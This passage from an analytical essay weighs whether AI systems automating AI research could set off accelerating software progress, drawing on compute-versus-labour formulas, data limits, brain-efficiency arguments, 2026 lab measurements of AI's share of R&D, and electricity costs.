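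The record for this direction is shorter. Epoch AI found that the computation needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell 100-fold in three years, and it did not find a much larger reduction at a fixed level of ability. The computation needed to run the model would fall by less. If a network trains on 20 tokens per parameter, its training computation grows with the square of its size, so a 100-fold reduction leaves a network a tenth as large. Going from 1,000 watts to 12 this way would require training computation to fall about 7,000-fold.

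Reasoning ability per parameter gives a more encouraging estimate. Li cites a doubling time of 3.5 months for this measure. At that rate, halving a network's size seven times while keeping the same reasoning ability would take about two years, though the part that stores facts would not shrink with the rest.

### Experiments need chips as well as ideas

An AI company can copy its AI researchers, but it can't copy the chips they need for experiments. Forethought allows for this with a simple formula:

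research input = labour^0.5 × computing power^0.5

In Davidson and Houlden's formula, researchers who work 100 times as fast produce only ten times the research input if the number of chips is fixed. At the start of the loop, 30 times the speed makes progress 5.5 times as fast, and 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by 2.8. The combined speedup is about 15, which they lower to 8 to be cautious.

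Even this formula may be too optimistic, because it implies that more labour always helps. If every new idea needed a test run of a fixed size, extra researchers would add nothing once all the chips were busy.

The usual reply is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. They could test ideas on smaller networks, make fewer programming errors and stop hopeless runs sooner. AI researchers interviewed for the forecast *AI 2027* guessed that having a tenth of the computing power would slow them down by 40 percent. The formula implies a 68 percent slowdown, so the researchers thought chips mattered less than Forethought does. However, they were imagining a modest change to their own jobs, not a workforce 900 times as productive.

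Estimates of how much faster researchers must work to double the overall pace of AI progress vary widely. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, gets 3.5 times from a formula much like Forethought's. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about 5, and disputes an Anthropic statement that implies about 40. If Anthropic is right, chips would limit the loop far more than Forethought expects. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that computing power already limits its progress and may become more important as other obstacles shrink.

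Past gains may also have depended on machines getting bigger. Some methods help large networks much more than small ones, so researchers would have had less to discover if their networks had stayed the same size. In a later article on data shortages, Forethought accepts that this might halve r and could "very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". If r fell from 1.2 to 0.6, each doubling would take 15 percent longer than the last. The estimate of 1.2 may already include some of that reduction, since Davidson and Houlden adjusted for fixed hardware.

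This objection applies even more strongly to an AI that redesigns itself to use less energy. Such an AI would be shrinking its network, so methods that work only at large scale would stop working.

### Learning without human examples

Language models learned from human writing, and the supply of good human writing is limited. Forethought replies that better software, by definition, gets the same ability from less computation and data. Researchers can also reuse the same data in every experiment.

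Data quality is a more serious concern. Companies now pay experts to write demonstrations and design difficult exercises, but once an AI is better than the experts, it has to produce better examples than any that exist. Forethought thinks this is possible, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. Developers can also have a model use more computation on a problem, then train it on its best answers.

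The most relevant difficulty for new architectures is what Forethought calls a paradigm tax. Today's models can work well with the Transformer because their training data includes many articles, tutorials and programs about it. An AI that invented a replacement would have no such material about the new architecture. It might be worse at improving the new architecture than the old one, at least until it had written a large body of examples or become able to learn from fewer.

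Forethought argues that these problems would slow each step by about the same proportion, so a loop that was going to accelerate would still accelerate. For example, if every step took 50 percent longer, later steps would still be shorter than earlier ones. This follows only if the proportion stays constant. If useful training data became harder to produce with each generation, r would fall, and nobody has yet observed enough generations to know whether that would happen.

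### How good the brain's algorithms are

Cannell argues that evolution and engineers independently reached similar software solutions. Such agreement would be surprising if far better algorithms were easy to find. This argument doesn't depend on his disputed model of wires.

Davidson and Houlden answer that evolution had to work within limits that computers don't share. Signals in the brain travel slowly. A synapse can adjust only in response to nearby activity, while a computer can calculate how every weight in a network affects the final error and change them all together. Unlike a brain, a computer can also use the same weights in many places at once, as the Transformer does. The instructions for building the whole brain also have to fit in the genome, which holds at most about 10^9 bits.

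They concede that computers have constraints of their own, such as slow access to memory. Evolution could also adapt the brain's cells and its algorithms to each other, while an AI that changed only its software would have to run on its existing chips.

The two searches were not fully separate either, since engineers borrowed the idea of an artificial neuron from biology. But Cannell's view fits the record so far. Training the largest models still takes about 100 times as many operations as a brain performs in 30 years, if both estimates are right, and no one has shown that a machine can learn as broadly as a person with fewer operations than a brain uses. The gains of up to ten orders of magnitude beyond the brain remain untested.

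### What AI companies measured in 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's research and development AI performs. Anthropic's first estimate is that its model Claude led 26 percent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked without people.

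The 26 percent is Claude's share of the work, and it doesn't measure how many of the ideas came from Claude. If people thought of every new architecture and Claude built and tested them all, its share could be close to 100 percent even though it had invented nothing.

OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double the share in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Some of the increase may have come from researchers choosing different tasks to give the agents. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent of the time at launching them.

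These tasks are much shorter than the work of developing a new architecture. In OpenAI's September report, high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote, and people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than AI at choosing promising directions. The best sign of a change is that one of them credited Codex with key insights into GPT-6.2 Astra, though it is unclear from the published accounts whether those insights concerned its architecture.

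The most direct evidence of a feedback loop comes from METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI systems. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but called that number very uncertain.

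Kwa had reached a similar figure by another route in July. Anthropic's staff were producing eight times as much code per person as before 2025. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives:

8^0.5 = 2.8 times the output per researcher

2.8^0.55 = 1.8 times the overall pace of progress

The second line accounts for how computing power limits research. For output per researcher, Kwa prefers 2.5 to 2.8 because AI writes longer code and some of it is barely useful. Kwa also notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

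Outsiders can't check most of METR's finding, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The score METR used also covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify. METR saw no serious obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but was not confident of this. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's summary in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR's report also concludes that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

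Faster progress doesn't by itself prove that AI is the cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a 90 percent acceleration in April 2024, before AI agents did much research, and linked it to reasoning models and a new focus on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). OpenAI's results are also less dramatic than Anthropic's. OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year in Epoch AI's own estimate since late 2024.

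A doubled pace of research is also weak evidence about r. Adding a large AI workforce would speed up research even if r were 0.5, because progress would start out eight times faster than today before slowing. To show that r is above 1, a company's software would have to double in less and less time while its computing power stayed the same. In practice, computing power is growing too, and Kwa estimates that it triples each year.

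Measured rates of algorithmic progress don't isolate the effect of new architectures. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms make the main stage of training ten times as efficient about every two years. At that rate, a gain of 12 orders of magnitude would take about 24 years, or about 12 years at double the pace. Forethought thinks that much of the measured gain may come from better data. If so, an AI could keep up the trend for some time without finding a better architecture.

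### When energy use stops mattering

Steven Byrnes, one of the winners of the prize contest over Cannell's essay, argued that a machine doesn't need to beat the brain on energy to transform the economy. An AI that matched a person but used 1,000 times the power of a 20-watt brain would draw 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour:

20 kilowatts × $0.10 = $2 per hour

The US federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour. Running the machine all day would use $48 of electricity, while the median OpenAI researcher used AI agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026. Byrnes expected the world to run out of chips for such machines long before it ran out of electricity to power them.

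The argument holds only if the machine needs no more than a few thousand times the brain's power. The table applies the same electricity price to several estimates of what it takes to match a brain. It uses Sharma's figure of one trillion operations per joule for the first three.

| Basis | Power | Electricity per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 10^15 FLOP/s | 1 kilowatt | $0.10 |
| Carlsmith, 10^17 FLOP/s | 100 kilowatts | $10 |
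| Carlsmith, 10^21 FLOP/s | 1 gigawatt | $100,000 |
| Stiefel and Coggan, corrected, with simplified neurons and Frontier's efficiency | 16 gigawatts | $1.6 million |

The machine would still be cheaper than most skilled workers in rich countries at 10^17 FLOP/s, but at 10^21 it would be far too expensive for ordinary work. Whether anyone could use it would then depend on its efficiency.

Energy also matters wherever a machine has to carry its own supply. A robot with a 2-kilowatt-hour battery could run a 20-kilowatt AI for six minutes if it used no energy to move. It could instead connect by radio to an AI in a data centre, but only where it had a good connection and could tolerate the delay.

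The electricity supply would limit how many of these machines could run, even if each cost little per hour. The world generates less than 5 trillion watts, enough to run at most 250 million of them. Running one for each of the eight billion people alive would take more than 30 times as much electricity.

The feedback loop would reach this limit much sooner. If an AI company replaced each of its 1,000 researchers with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast, it would have the equivalent of 900,000 researchers. At 20 kilowatts per person-equivalent, they would need 18 gigawatts, which few companies could obtain at any price. At 1 kilowatt they would need 0.9 gigawatts, and at 12 watts only 11 megawatts. The company would have a strong reason to make its AI more efficient, but it would probably use the savings to run more AI researchers.
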